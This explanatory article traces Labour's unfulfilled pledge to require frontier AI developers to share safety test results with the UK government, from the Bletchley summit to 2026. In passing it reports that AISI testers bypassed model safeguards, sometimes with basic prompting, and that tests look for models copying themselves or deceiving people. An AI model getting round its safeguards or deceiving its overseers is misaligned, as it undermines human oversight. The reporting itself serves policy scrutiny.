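# Labour's pledge to make frontier AI firms share safety test results with the UK government

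## The voluntary testing agreement made at Bletchley Park

In 2023 and 2024 the British Labour Party, then in opposition, promised a law that would make the companies building the most powerful AI models share their safety test results with the government. Peter Kyle, the party's shadow science and technology secretary, made the promise. He wanted to replace a voluntary testing agreement that the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak had announced in November 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park. Labour won the July 2024 general election, but by early December 2026 it had introduced no bill to carry out the promise, and government testing of these models in Britain still depended on the developers' consent.

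### What safety tests look for

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety tests look for abilities that could do serious harm, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to keep users from those abilities.

The British government tests AI models through the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) sets out its early priorities. The institute wanted to know how far a model helps someone plan a chemical, biological or cyber attack, and whether the model can act on its own in worrying ways, such as copying itself online or deceiving people. It also planned to study effects on individuals and society. Some of its methods are quick and shallow, such as large sets of questions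 that a computer marks. Others take weeks, such as "red-teaming", in which experts try to break the model's safeguards, and "human uplift" studies, in which researchers compare people who use the model for a task with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

Work that AISI did around the time of the summit shows why a government might want test results early. Its researchers worked with the firm Faculty AI to try to bypass the safeguards of language models already in use. Basic prompting worked immediately. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours, and AISI judged them within reach of fairly unskilled attackers. A developer that learns of such a weakness before release can fix it or hold the model back, before anyone else has a chance to exploit it.

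Developers test their own models, but they have a financial interest in the results and lack the secret intelligence about weapons and attackers available to a state.

### What the summit agreed

In June 2023, before the Bletchley summit, Sunak told an audience at London Tech Week that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give British researchers early access to new models, Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. The summit was meant to widen this promise into an international arrangement.

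The text of the agreement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is a short chair's statement of what participants concluded on 2 November 2023, the summit's second day. It lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom. The companies listed are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the summit's general declaration on AI safety the day before, but is not on this list.

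These participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. They acknowledged that tests for harmful capabilities "should be conducted before and after" a model's deployment, particularly where national security and public safety are at stake. Governments planned to build their own testing capacity and, if they could do so securely, to share evaluation results with other countries where a model would be deployed. All participants expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into practice.

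The Bletchley Park statement sets no deadline for developers to offer a model for testing and no minimum testing period. It does not specify what kind of access testers should have or which documents and results a company must hand over, and it includes no penalty for a company that hands over nothing. Strictly speaking, no company committed in it to giving any particular government any particular model.

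The governments recognised a role in seeing that outside evaluations take place for models developed "within their countries". This wording matters for Britain because most of the listed developers are American. The statement preserves the responsibility of other governments to protect their own citizens where a model is deployed, but it gives them no right of access.

In the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Sunak called the outcome a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models together before and after release. He said that the public should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework". The press release also quotes Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, who thought voluntary commitments were good but not "meaningful without more accountability". According to Bracknell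 News, Sunak thought that "binding requirements" would probably be needed in time, but that for now it was better to move quickly without laws.

Much of the later argument about broken promises stems from this difference between Sunak's speech and the text of the statement. A company that skipped British testing would fall short of what the speech had led people to expect, but it would be much harder to show that the company had violated the statement.

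### Receiving results and testing the model

Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched AISI at the Bletchley summit as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By February 2024 it had about two dozen researchers, too few to test every new model, so it chose models by their likely danger, judged by signs such as the computing power used to train them.

AISI has no legal powers over developers, and in 2024 it described itself as "not a regulator" and as a "secondary check". It does not certify models as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. It keeps its methods confidential and publishes only part of what it finds.

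A government can learn about a model's dangers in two ways, which public debate often confuses. It can receive the results of tests that the developer ran or commissioned, or it can get access to the model and run tests itself. Access before the model's public release is called pre-release access.

Test results are easy to share, and they can be very informative because the people who trained a model know it best. But the developer also chooses the tests, decides how hard to push the model, and writes up the outcome. A government official who sees only the report cannot tell whether a low score on a bioweapons test means that the model is incapable or that the company did not push it very hard.

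After about a year of work, UK AISI set out what good testing requires in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Testers need both the version of the model meant for the public and a version that its makers have trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. They also need to be able to switch safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means giving it extra training on a particular kind of task. Otherwise they may measure the model's safeguards rather than its underlying abilities.

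Testing also takes time. AISI estimated that its lightest, automated round would take one to two weeks. If the results were alarming, a round with more manual work would take another week or two, and the deepest investigations would take several weeks. A company trying to release a product before a competitor may not want to wait that long.

AISI asked developers for the results of their internal evaluations, which it uses to calibrate its own, as well as for access to their models. A law that required companies to share results would meet the first request but would not give AISI access to the models. A company can also give testers access to a model for a few days while withholding its most worrying internal findings.

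### The first year of testing

AISI announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release, according to *Third progress report* by AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth (2024).

Politico reported that spring that the commitments were falling through. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with AISI before deployment, and only Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful model then available to the public, without allowing time for British testing beforehand. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

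UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) is at least compatible with the press reports of limited access. It mentions tests on "a frontier model before it was deployed", in the singular, and does not name the developer. It also describes "real engagement" from the leading companies and says more detail will follow. AISI uses code names for developers and for each pre-release exercise to protect commercial secrets, so outsiders had little means of checking who was cooperating. Access in the first six months was probably limited, though perhaps not quite as limited as the press reports suggested.

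Pre-release testing had improved by the end of 2024. AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested two important models before release and published summaries. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, one of the reports published by the American standards agency NIST, covers a model that Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. On a British set of 47 cybersecurity challenges, 32 of them private, the model solved 36% of "apprentice"-level tasks, compared with 29% for the best comparison model. British testers also found that they could routinely get around the version of the safeguards they examined. AISI chose not to publish its findings on biology.

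The second report, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, covers a model released on 5 December 2024. Its apprentice-level score was again 36%, this time below the best comparison model's 46%. The version the testers received had trouble using software tools, which they had to work around, and they warned that a better-tuned version might score higher.

In both cases the institutes gave the developer their findings before release, as Sunak had said would happen. They published the Claude summary four weeks after the model's release and the o1 summary about two weeks after. Both reports call the findings preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources. The arrangement did not oblige Anthropic to delay or change its model after the testers had beaten its safeguards.

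### What Seoul added

On 21 May 2024, at a summit that Britain hosted with South Korea, 16 companies signed a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list of signatories in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes most of the Bletchley companies and newcomers such as Samsung, the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

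These commitments are more specific than the Bletchley text. Each company would publish a framework for measuring the risks of its frontier models before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies also promised to assess risks before deployment, to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to disclose "how, if at all" governments take part in the assessment.

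The words "if at all" meant that a company could keep that promise by announcing that no government had been involved. Computer Weekly noted that the pledge of openness also let companies withhold information that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, though they should still share fuller details with "trusted actors" such as governments. That last provision is the closest the voluntary system came to a promise to send governments test results, and it too had no legal force. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

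### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented dispute over these promises involves Google, whose AI division had fared best in the 2024 press reports. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, saying the model beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins".

On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already run safety tests. Google had by then opened the model to all its free users, as TIME later pointed out. When Fortune journalists asked whether AISI had taken part, Google did not answer, according to a timeline in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a short model card, a document in which developers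 describe a model and its testing. On 28 April it added a 17-page document that detailed particular evaluations and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

On 29 August PauseAI UK, the group's British branch, published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind. The press reported 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, and the list later grew to 63, including the former defence secretary Lord Browne and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust" and asked it to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the outside testers of each model and the dates of their work.

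Google rejected the charge, saying that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The company also told TIME that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release on 25 March.

Giving AISI late access did not clearly violate the Seoul commitments, because Google said it had tested the model internally before release and the commitments required outside evaluations only "as appropriate". There is a stronger case that Google broke the commitments on disclosure. It took five months to confirm that a government body had tested its model, and naming AISI seems unlikely to have revealed a commercial secret. Testing only after release also plainly did not match Sunak's description of the Bletchley agreement.

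Other companies also fell short on disclosure. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, Nolan wrote, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". According to TIME, xAI had still published nothing on the safety of Grok 4, which it had released in July. These failures to inform the public do not show what the companies told AISI in private.

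### Where access stood at the end of 2025

*Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), gave a much more positive account of the year. It reported that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025. AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards against biological misuse had uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. It had a new research partnership with Google DeepMind, and the government had signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that included commitments to work with AISI. Such memoranda normally create no enforceable duty.

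UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the average success rate of models on apprentice-level cyber tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The institute found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested, although some safeguards had become far harder to break. The expert effort required differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

Voluntary access had produced a good deal more knowledge than the sceptics of spring 2024 had reason to expect. The report does not show how much of it was gained before release, because its total of 30 includes models tested before release and after it. It also pools its results and deliberately avoids comparing named models or developers, so readers cannot tell which companies gave AISI early access, how long the testers had, or which companies refused them access.

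## What Peter Kyle promised, November 2023 to July 2024

Kyle first made the pledge on 2 November 2023, the day Sunak announced the voluntary testing agreement. He had held Labour's science and technology brief only since a reshuffle that September, according to the New Statesman. *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (Lloyd, 2023) reported that a Labour government would require companies to tell the government before training a model above a set level of capability, and to carry out safety tests under independent oversight. Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* (2023) also listed a requirement for tough information security, which presumably meant protecting models from theft. Kyle said the rules would cover a "small group of companies" whose models could help terrorists build weapons or undermine elections.

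Neither report mentions sharing test results. Under the pledge as they describe it, a company could have announced its model, tested it under supervision and kept the findings to itself, unless the supervisor passed them on.

On 4 February 2024, Kyle added a duty to share test data. He told the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* that Labour would "move from a voluntary code to a statutory code", and that companies would have to "release all of the test data" and tell the government what they were testing for. Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing* lists this duty alongside the November duties on notification and testing, which makes this the fullest version of the pledge.

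Later versions of the pledge were less detailed. In the House of Commons on 21 February, Kyle spoke only of "mandatory reporting of frontier AI". In March he told business leaders that Labour was working on an AI strategy document, according to UKTN's *Labour to publish AI strategy and revamp tech regulation, says Peter Kyle* (2024). On 12 June, three weeks before the election, he told London Tech Week that Labour would "require the frontier AI labs to release their safety data" and put AISI "on a statutory footing", meaning a basis in an Act of Parliament. Davies's account of the speech, *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*, does not mention notification or independent oversight. According to Davies, Kyle also reassured industry that he did not want to disrupt the voluntary code, only to maintain its standards and bind new entrants to them.

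Labour published its manifesto the next day. The chapter on the economy, *Kickstart economic growth*, promises "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The same sentence also promises a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes, but it does not mention tests or results. The law firm Akin Gump pointed out in *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024) that Labour had not confirmed which companies it meant. The promise about test results therefore rested on Kyle's interviews and speeches, and a Labour government could have passed quite a different AI law and still kept its manifesto promise.

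Kyle also made the change sound smaller than it was. He said in June that Labour would "legislate the standards that are already in the voluntary code", but the Bletchley statement contained no promise to hand over test results, and the Seoul commitments, made three weeks earlier, only came close to one. The day after the election, the newsletter Transformer predicted that the law would turn the Seoul commitments into legal duties, requiring companies to write policies for managing dangerous capabilities, follow them and run the relevant tests. That was a reasonable guess, but it emphasized different duties from the ones Kyle had stressed in February.

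### One model under the pledge

The February version would require AI firms to notify the government, test their models and share the results. Suppose Parliament had passed it as Kyle described it, and an American company with a London office was planning a new model called Heron.

The company must first work out whether it has to notify anyone. Kyle never said where the threshold would lie, and the duty applies before training, when nobody can yet measure what Heron can do. The Conservative government had faced the same problem. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), a consultation response from its science and technology department (DSIT), suggested forecasting a model's abilities from the computing power used to train it and from tests of capability in risky areas. Computing power is easy to count in advance, but a threshold based on it alone would miss a smaller but dangerous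 model. A threshold based on abilities would depend on the company's own predictions.

It is also unclear whether the law would apply to Heron. Kyle did not say whether a company would be covered because it trained a model in Britain, had an office there or offered the model to British users. If the law applied only to models trained in Britain, it would have missed much of the industry, which was largely American. Including any model offered to British users would have covered more companies, but the government would then have had to enforce the law against companies whose staff, computers and records were mostly abroad.

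Heron finishes training and the company tests it. "Independent oversight" could mean that AISI runs its own tests, that an outside auditor checks the company's methods, or that an official reads and approves the test plan. Kyle told the BBC that the process would help AISI to "reassure the public", so he probably had AISI in mind as the overseer. But he did not explain what powers a statutory footing would give the institute. None of the versions clearly promises pre-release access. If the overseer only watches the company's tests, AISI might not get to use Heron before the public does.

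Taken literally, "all of the test data" would include every question put to Heron, every answer, and the scores of early versions that the company later changed, but the phrase could also mean just a summary report. If an early version of Heron gave good advice on growing a dangerous pathogen, and the company then added safeguards and tested it again, the government would see both results under the literal reading. A summary might include only the second, in which case the government would never learn what Heron could do for someone who broke the safeguards. The pledge also set no deadline, so the law could have allowed delays like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

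Kyle seems to have used "release" to mean giving the results to the government, since he explained that "we can see exactly what is happening", although the word normally suggests publication. Keeping the results from the public would make more sense, because some of Heron's would be useful to terrorists and others to competitors. Kyle did not say who in government could read them or whether AISI could pass them to its counterparts abroad.

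If the final results were alarming and the company released Heron anyway, it would still have obeyed the law, because it had notified the government, tested the model and shared the results. Kyle never proposed a power to stop a release. Britain has similar powers over other products. DSIT notes that the medicines regulator, for example, can require a company to take an unsafe medical device off the market. The pledge would have given ministers a valuable warning, which they could have used to press the company for changes or to prepare the security services, but it would have fallen well short of giving them control over dangerous models.

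The company might also refuse to send anything. Kyle named no fine, criminal offence or enforcement body, and without a penalty a statutory code would have worked much like the voluntary one.

Gaps like these are not unusual, because opposition parties rarely publish draft clauses, but Labour had still not filled them after it won the election. On 17 July 2024, the lawyers Deniston, Edwards and Bond wrote in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* that the party's overall approach "remains unclear". They said only that the duties Kyle had described in February might form part of it.

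### Why Kyle wanted a law

Kyle justified the pledge mainly by pointing to social media. He told the BBC that legislators and regulators had been "behind the curve" on it, and that Labour would not let that happen again with AI. The comparison was topical because the mother of Brianna Ghey, a murdered teenager, had just called for tighter controls on social media for children under 16.

The case for a reporting duty is in one respect stronger for AI than it was for social media. Parents, teachers and journalists could see much of what happened on social media for themselves, but only specialist tests may show whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and the developer may be the only one who has run them.

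Kyle also wanted to reassure the public that somebody independent was examining the most advanced systems, and he argued that clear rules would give companies the certainty to invest. The investment argument is hard to assess because the rules were so unclear.

Labour's Matt Rodda had already made what is probably the best argument for a law, in the Commons debate of 9 November 2023 transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). He asked how the government would compel a new company with advanced models to join the voluntary scheme, and what would happen if an existing member stopped cooperating. Donelan's long reply answered neither question. Rodda's argument holds even if no company has behaved badly, because a voluntary scheme covers only the companies that choose to take part, and those may not be the ones that most need watching.

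### The Sunak government's case for waiting

Donelan argued in that debate that a bill would take about a year, while the next generation of models would arrive within six months. That was a good reason to make a voluntary agreement first, but a much weaker reason not to start on a bill at the same time, since more generations would follow.

The government set out its full case on 6 February 2024, two days after Kyle's BBC interview, in DSIT's consultation response. It argued that binding rules introduced too soon, even narrow ones, could miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation, while voluntary measures would let officials learn what worked. The voluntary approach had already led companies to disclose some information. Before the Bletchley summit, Donelan had asked seven frontier AI companies in writing to publish their safety policies, and all seven did.

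The document also set conditions for legislating. Ministers would have to conclude that existing measures were no longer adequate and that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. They would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out the voluntary measures effectively. Finally, they would need to be sure that a law could reduce the risks significantly without unduly harming innovation and competition.

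The government had largely conceded Kyle's point in principle, though, and by February 2024 the two parties mainly disagreed about timing. The government expected every country to want mandatory rules for these models eventually. It accepted that commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and that voluntary arrangements would become much harder to manage if more companies built powerful systems. Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals ‘binding’ safety requirements* (2024) called this the first time the government had recognised that voluntary commitments might not be enough.

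The case for waiting was reasonable for some kinds of law. A government that does not yet understand a technology may well ban the wrong thing or write a safety standard that is useless within a year. The case was less convincing against a duty to share test results, because such a duty would help the government learn about the risks. The consultation response described the government's first challenge as "one of knowledge". The condition about confidence in the companies also began to look doubtful that spring, after Politico reported on missing pre-release access.

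Andrew Griffith, the Conservative science minister, replied to Kyle that Labour did "not have a plan" for balancing safety and growth. This was partly fair, given how much the pledge left open.

### Whether the United States and the EU had already acted

Kyle said in November 2023 that the US and the EU were "moving ahead with real safeguards". He had gone further by February, when he told Donelan that her government, in its own white paper, expected every jurisdiction to need mandatory reporting. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024) records him saying, "The United States has already done it. The EU has already done it." Donelan replied that Britain led the world on AI safety and had the first institute doing pre-deployment testing, but she did not address his comparison with the US and the EU.

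He paraphrased the government's document rather freely. It predicted "targeted mandatory interventions", which could cover many kinds of rule, and mentioned mandatory reporting as something the United States was "beginning to explore".

On the United States Kyle was mostly right. President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three days before Kyle's first version of the pledge. The text, in the Federal Register (2023), gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from developers under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The companies would have to report:

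- any current or planned training of a powerful model, and how they protected the work from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how they guarded them
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what they had done to make it safer.

Until federal guidance on red-teaming was ready, the results had to cover any tests the company had run related to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using the model to influence events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

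The order also set a threshold, which Kyle's pledge did not. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

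If Heron was large enough, its makers would therefore have had to tell the American government about their plans and send it their test results. But the reporting rule did not require them to run any tests or accept an independent overseer. The rule matched two of the three duties in Kyle's February version. It did not directly help Britain, because the reports went to the American government.

Kyle was wrong about the EU, which had not yet passed its Artificial Intelligence Act. In the November debate, the Conservative MP Greg Clark had said, more accurately, that the EU "is finalising" the Act. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the text in December 2023, but the European Parliament did not vote for it until 13 March 2024, three weeks after Kyle's question. The Act came into force that August, and its duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

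Biden had created the American rule by executive order, so his successor could cancel it without asking Congress. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked 78 measures. CIO Dive reported that Trump called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome. He partly changed course in June 2026 with a new order that expands government oversight of advanced models on a voluntary basis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kyle had proposed an Act of Parliament, which a later British government could not have cancelled by signing an order.

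## The frontier AI bill that was planned and not introduced

Labour won the election on 4 July 2024, and the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, put Kyle in charge of DSIT, the department that contained AISI. Kyle was now in a position to write a bill, which is how an Act of Parliament begins.

The government announced its first legislative programme on 17 July 2024 in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads out at the start of a parliamentary session. King Charles said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. The published text, *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), gives the names of planned bills in brackets after the relevant sentences, including bills for an independent football regulator and local bus services. It lists no bill after the sentence on AI, which comes at the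 end of a paragraph about employment rights.

Deniston and colleagues noted that newspapers had predicted an AI bill, and guessed that a government less than two weeks old had not had time to work out the details. The programme contained more than 35 new bills, according to Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024). DSIT was expected to consult the public on AI legislation but had set no timetable, according to a Financial Times report cited by Euronews (2024).

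### A law no stricter than the voluntary commitments

According to the trade magazine Computing, Kyle promised companies once he was in office that the bill would be small and would not become a "Christmas tree bill", Westminster's term for a bill loaded with extra measures. At a Financial Times conference in November 2024, he said it would do two things. It would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding on leading developers, although he thought the agreements were working, and it would turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day. Tech Monitor reported that Kyle said the government would legislate in 2025 and present the bill in the session of Parliament then under way.

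The science minister, Lord Vallance, gave the House of Lords a similar account on 21 November. He said the binding requirements would apply to a "handful of companies" and build on the Bletchley and Seoul agreements, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript of the debate, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

Kyle explained the plan most fully on 3 December, in evidence to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2024). When the Labour MP Allison Gardner asked him what the main parts of the bill would be, he replied, "I am not changing the voluntary code itself," and said he would only give it legal force. He repeated the point for the benefit of the industry, "which might be listening". He argued that a law was needed because nobody could go on television and justify leaving such a powerful technology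 to a voluntary code among the companies. Hersey (2024) reported the same message from the hearing in *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law*.

Kyle later asked the committee to correct "the voluntary code" in the transcript to "the voluntary commitments agreed at the AI Safety Summits". Neither the Bletchley statement nor the Seoul commitments clearly required companies to give the government their test results. If the law was going to be no stricter than those texts, the plan no longer included Kyle's February 2024 promise to obtain "all of the test data".

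It would also have been difficult to turn the summit texts into law without changing them. They are full of phrases such as "as appropriate" and "if at all", and companies could have obeyed a law that copied these while doing very little. Replacing them with firm duties would have made the law stricter than the commitments, and Kyle had ruled that out. The more definite promises made at Seoul, such as publishing a safety framework, would have been the easiest to enforce.

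Kyle was more ambitious about AISI's independence. He wanted its objectives set in statute so that it would stay out of "the rough and tumble of politics" and no minister, "including me", could play games with it. But he did not tell the committee that AISI would gain any power to demand models or documents, and the government's reply to the committee's report on AI governance suggests that it would not. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, summarises the reply in *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would shortly publish a consultation. It described AISI's statutory footing as a way to strengthen the institute's *voluntary* collaboration with developers.

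Kyle also told the MPs that AISI's testing made sure "all the issues you can imagine" were dealt with before a model was deployed. This was a considerable overstatement, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had released a model after British testers had routinely got around the safeguards they examined. If voluntary testing had worked as well as Kyle said, there would have been little need for his bill.

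### The delays of 2025

The government had not introduced the bill by Christmas. In February 2025 the press reported that ministers had delayed it until the summer at the earliest. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* attributed the new date to three unnamed Labour sources. Ministers were reconsidering their approach because President Trump opposed AI regulation, and they were reluctant to discourage investment by American technology companies.

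Several other outlets told the same story but add little independent support. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* and the law firm Lewis Silkin all relied on a Guardian report based on anonymous sources. City AM cited three sources, but they were probably the same ones the Guardian used.

The sources disagreed about whether a bill existed. According to Computing, one senior Labour figure said that the government had "no hard proposals" yet for the law's content. Another source thought that a bill had been ready before Christmas and that ministers had held it back for fear of making Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government published no draft that could settle the matter.

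Officially, the policy had not changed. A government spokesperson told City AM that ministers were refining their proposals and would launch a public consultation "in due course". The spokesperson's reported comments did not mention Trump.

The anonymous explanation is still plausible, because it fits what the government was doing in public. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rule in January. In February Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration that dozens of other countries signed at an AI summit in Paris. City AM also reported that Peter Mandelson, the British ambassador to Washington, had drafted proposals to make Britain the main hub for American AI investment.

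On 14 February Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he told Parliament in a written statement that the new name "better reflects the team’s essential remit" and the priorities it had always had (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). He could rename the institute himself because it was still part of his department. That would probably have been harder if Parliament had already made it a separate body, as he had proposed in December.

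Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, tried to fill the gap by reintroducing his own AI bill on 4 March. The law firm Lewis Silkin gave it little chance of becoming law because it lacked government support. Holmes complained that ministers had "changed tack, siding instead with the US and Big Tech".

The second postponement came in June 2025. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would cover copyright as well as safety, and he planned to introduce it in the next session of Parliament, probably after May 2026. Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation* attributes this explanation to Kyle, but also repeats the claim that ministers had delayed the earlier bill partly to align with the United States. The consultancy SEC Newgate also wrote that the wider bill might not appear until mid-2026.

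Copyright, a separate issue from dangerous models, had become urgent because newspapers and the creative industries were campaigning against the government's plan to let AI companies train their models on copyrighted works. Ministers wanted to respond to that campaign in the AI bill.

Kyle was now planning something close to the Christmas tree bill he had promised to avoid. The safety duties would have applied to a handful of companies, and even the previous Conservative government had accepted that such duties would eventually be necessary. The duties now had to wait for ministers to settle a much more bitter dispute involving publishers, musicians and most of the AI industry. With the new timetable, Kyle also broke his November 2024 promise to present the bill in the current session.

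### From test results to models

The bill the press described in 2025 differed from the law Kyle had promised in opposition. He had wanted companies to test their own models under independent oversight and give the government the results. According to City AM and Computing, the bill would have made companies submit their models to AISI for testing. Board Stewardship similarly mentions a duty to submit AI systems for "safety checks".

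None of these outlets attributes its description of the duty to a named minister. In public, Kyle and Vallance had talked only about making existing commitments binding. The press may therefore have made the plan sound firmer than it was, particularly as one of the Guardian's sources denied there were any hard proposals.

If the descriptions are right, the change may have followed from Kyle's decision to build on the voluntary agreements. Making the joint testing described at Bletchley compulsory would naturally mean requiring companies to give AISI access. In opposition, Kyle had promised both to put the voluntary code into law and to obtain the companies' test data, as though these were the same thing, but the two promises required quite different laws.

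A duty to submit models would have freed the government from relying on developers' own tests, but officials might not have learned what those tests found. A law could have required companies to provide both the model and the results, but no account of the bill mentions both.

The new duty would also have been harder on companies. A developer that has already tested its model can send in the results with little extra work. If it had to wait for AISI to finish testing, the law could have delayed a product launch by weeks. It is unclear from the press accounts whether companies would have had to wait, or whether AISI could have stopped a release. AISI would also have needed more staff, because it could no longer have chosen which covered models to test.

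So the planned duty seems to have become more burdensome just as ministers were becoming more worried about burdening American companies. This may be partly why the bill stalled, though no named minister has said so.

### Kyle's departure and the 2026 King's Speech

Starmer moved Kyle from technology secretary to business secretary on 5 September 2025, replacing Jonathan Reynolds. Liz Kendall became technology secretary. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* gives the date Reynolds's term ended, and Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2025) shows Kyle answering MPs' questions as business secretary that November.

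He had run DSIT for 14 months without introducing the bill, though he still seems to have taken the danger seriously. An opinion article from about that time, PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, quotes his warning that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Pressure was also growing in Parliament, where, according to SEC Newgate, more than 100 MPs and peers had joined calls for urgent regulation of frontier AI.

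The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, was the government's first opportunity to announce the comprehensive bill. The 2024 speech had included a cautious sentence about artificial intelligence, but *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) does not mention it. The government did announce a bill to reduce "the burden of unnecessary regulation" and another against late payments to small businesses, a cause Kyle had taken up as business secretary.

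Jones (2026) wrote in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* that an AI bill was "conspicuously absent" and that Labour had repeatedly committed to one. SCL's *King’s Speech 2026* (2026) found some measures affecting AI elsewhere in the programme, but no single AI bill. The speech gave no reason for the omission. The government had announced neither the narrow bill that Kyle postponed nor the wider one he had postponed it for.

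This did not prove that ministers had stopped working on the idea. Both King's Speeches end with the customary line "Other measures will be laid before you", so a government can still introduce a bill it has not announced. In September 2026 the Guardian reported that Starmer's ministers had worked on making pre-release testing compulsory before the plan lapsed. Starmer left office without introducing such a law, which would have gone much further than the one Kyle described to MPs in December 2024, because the summit commitments left companies free to decide when outside testing was appropriate.

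### The end of the science and technology department

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and immediately broke up DSIT. The three ministers most closely associated with AI legislation all left in the same reshuffle. Kendall left the government on 20 July, Young (2026) reported in *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*. Burnham sacked Kyle as business secretary, and Vallance also left.

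Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026) reports that Downing Street confirmed the science department would merge with the business department, a plan that universities and technology organisations had already criticised. In its *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026), published on 22 July, the government justified the merger by arguing that technology and innovation were "not separate sectors of our economy" and would contribute more to growth inside other departments.

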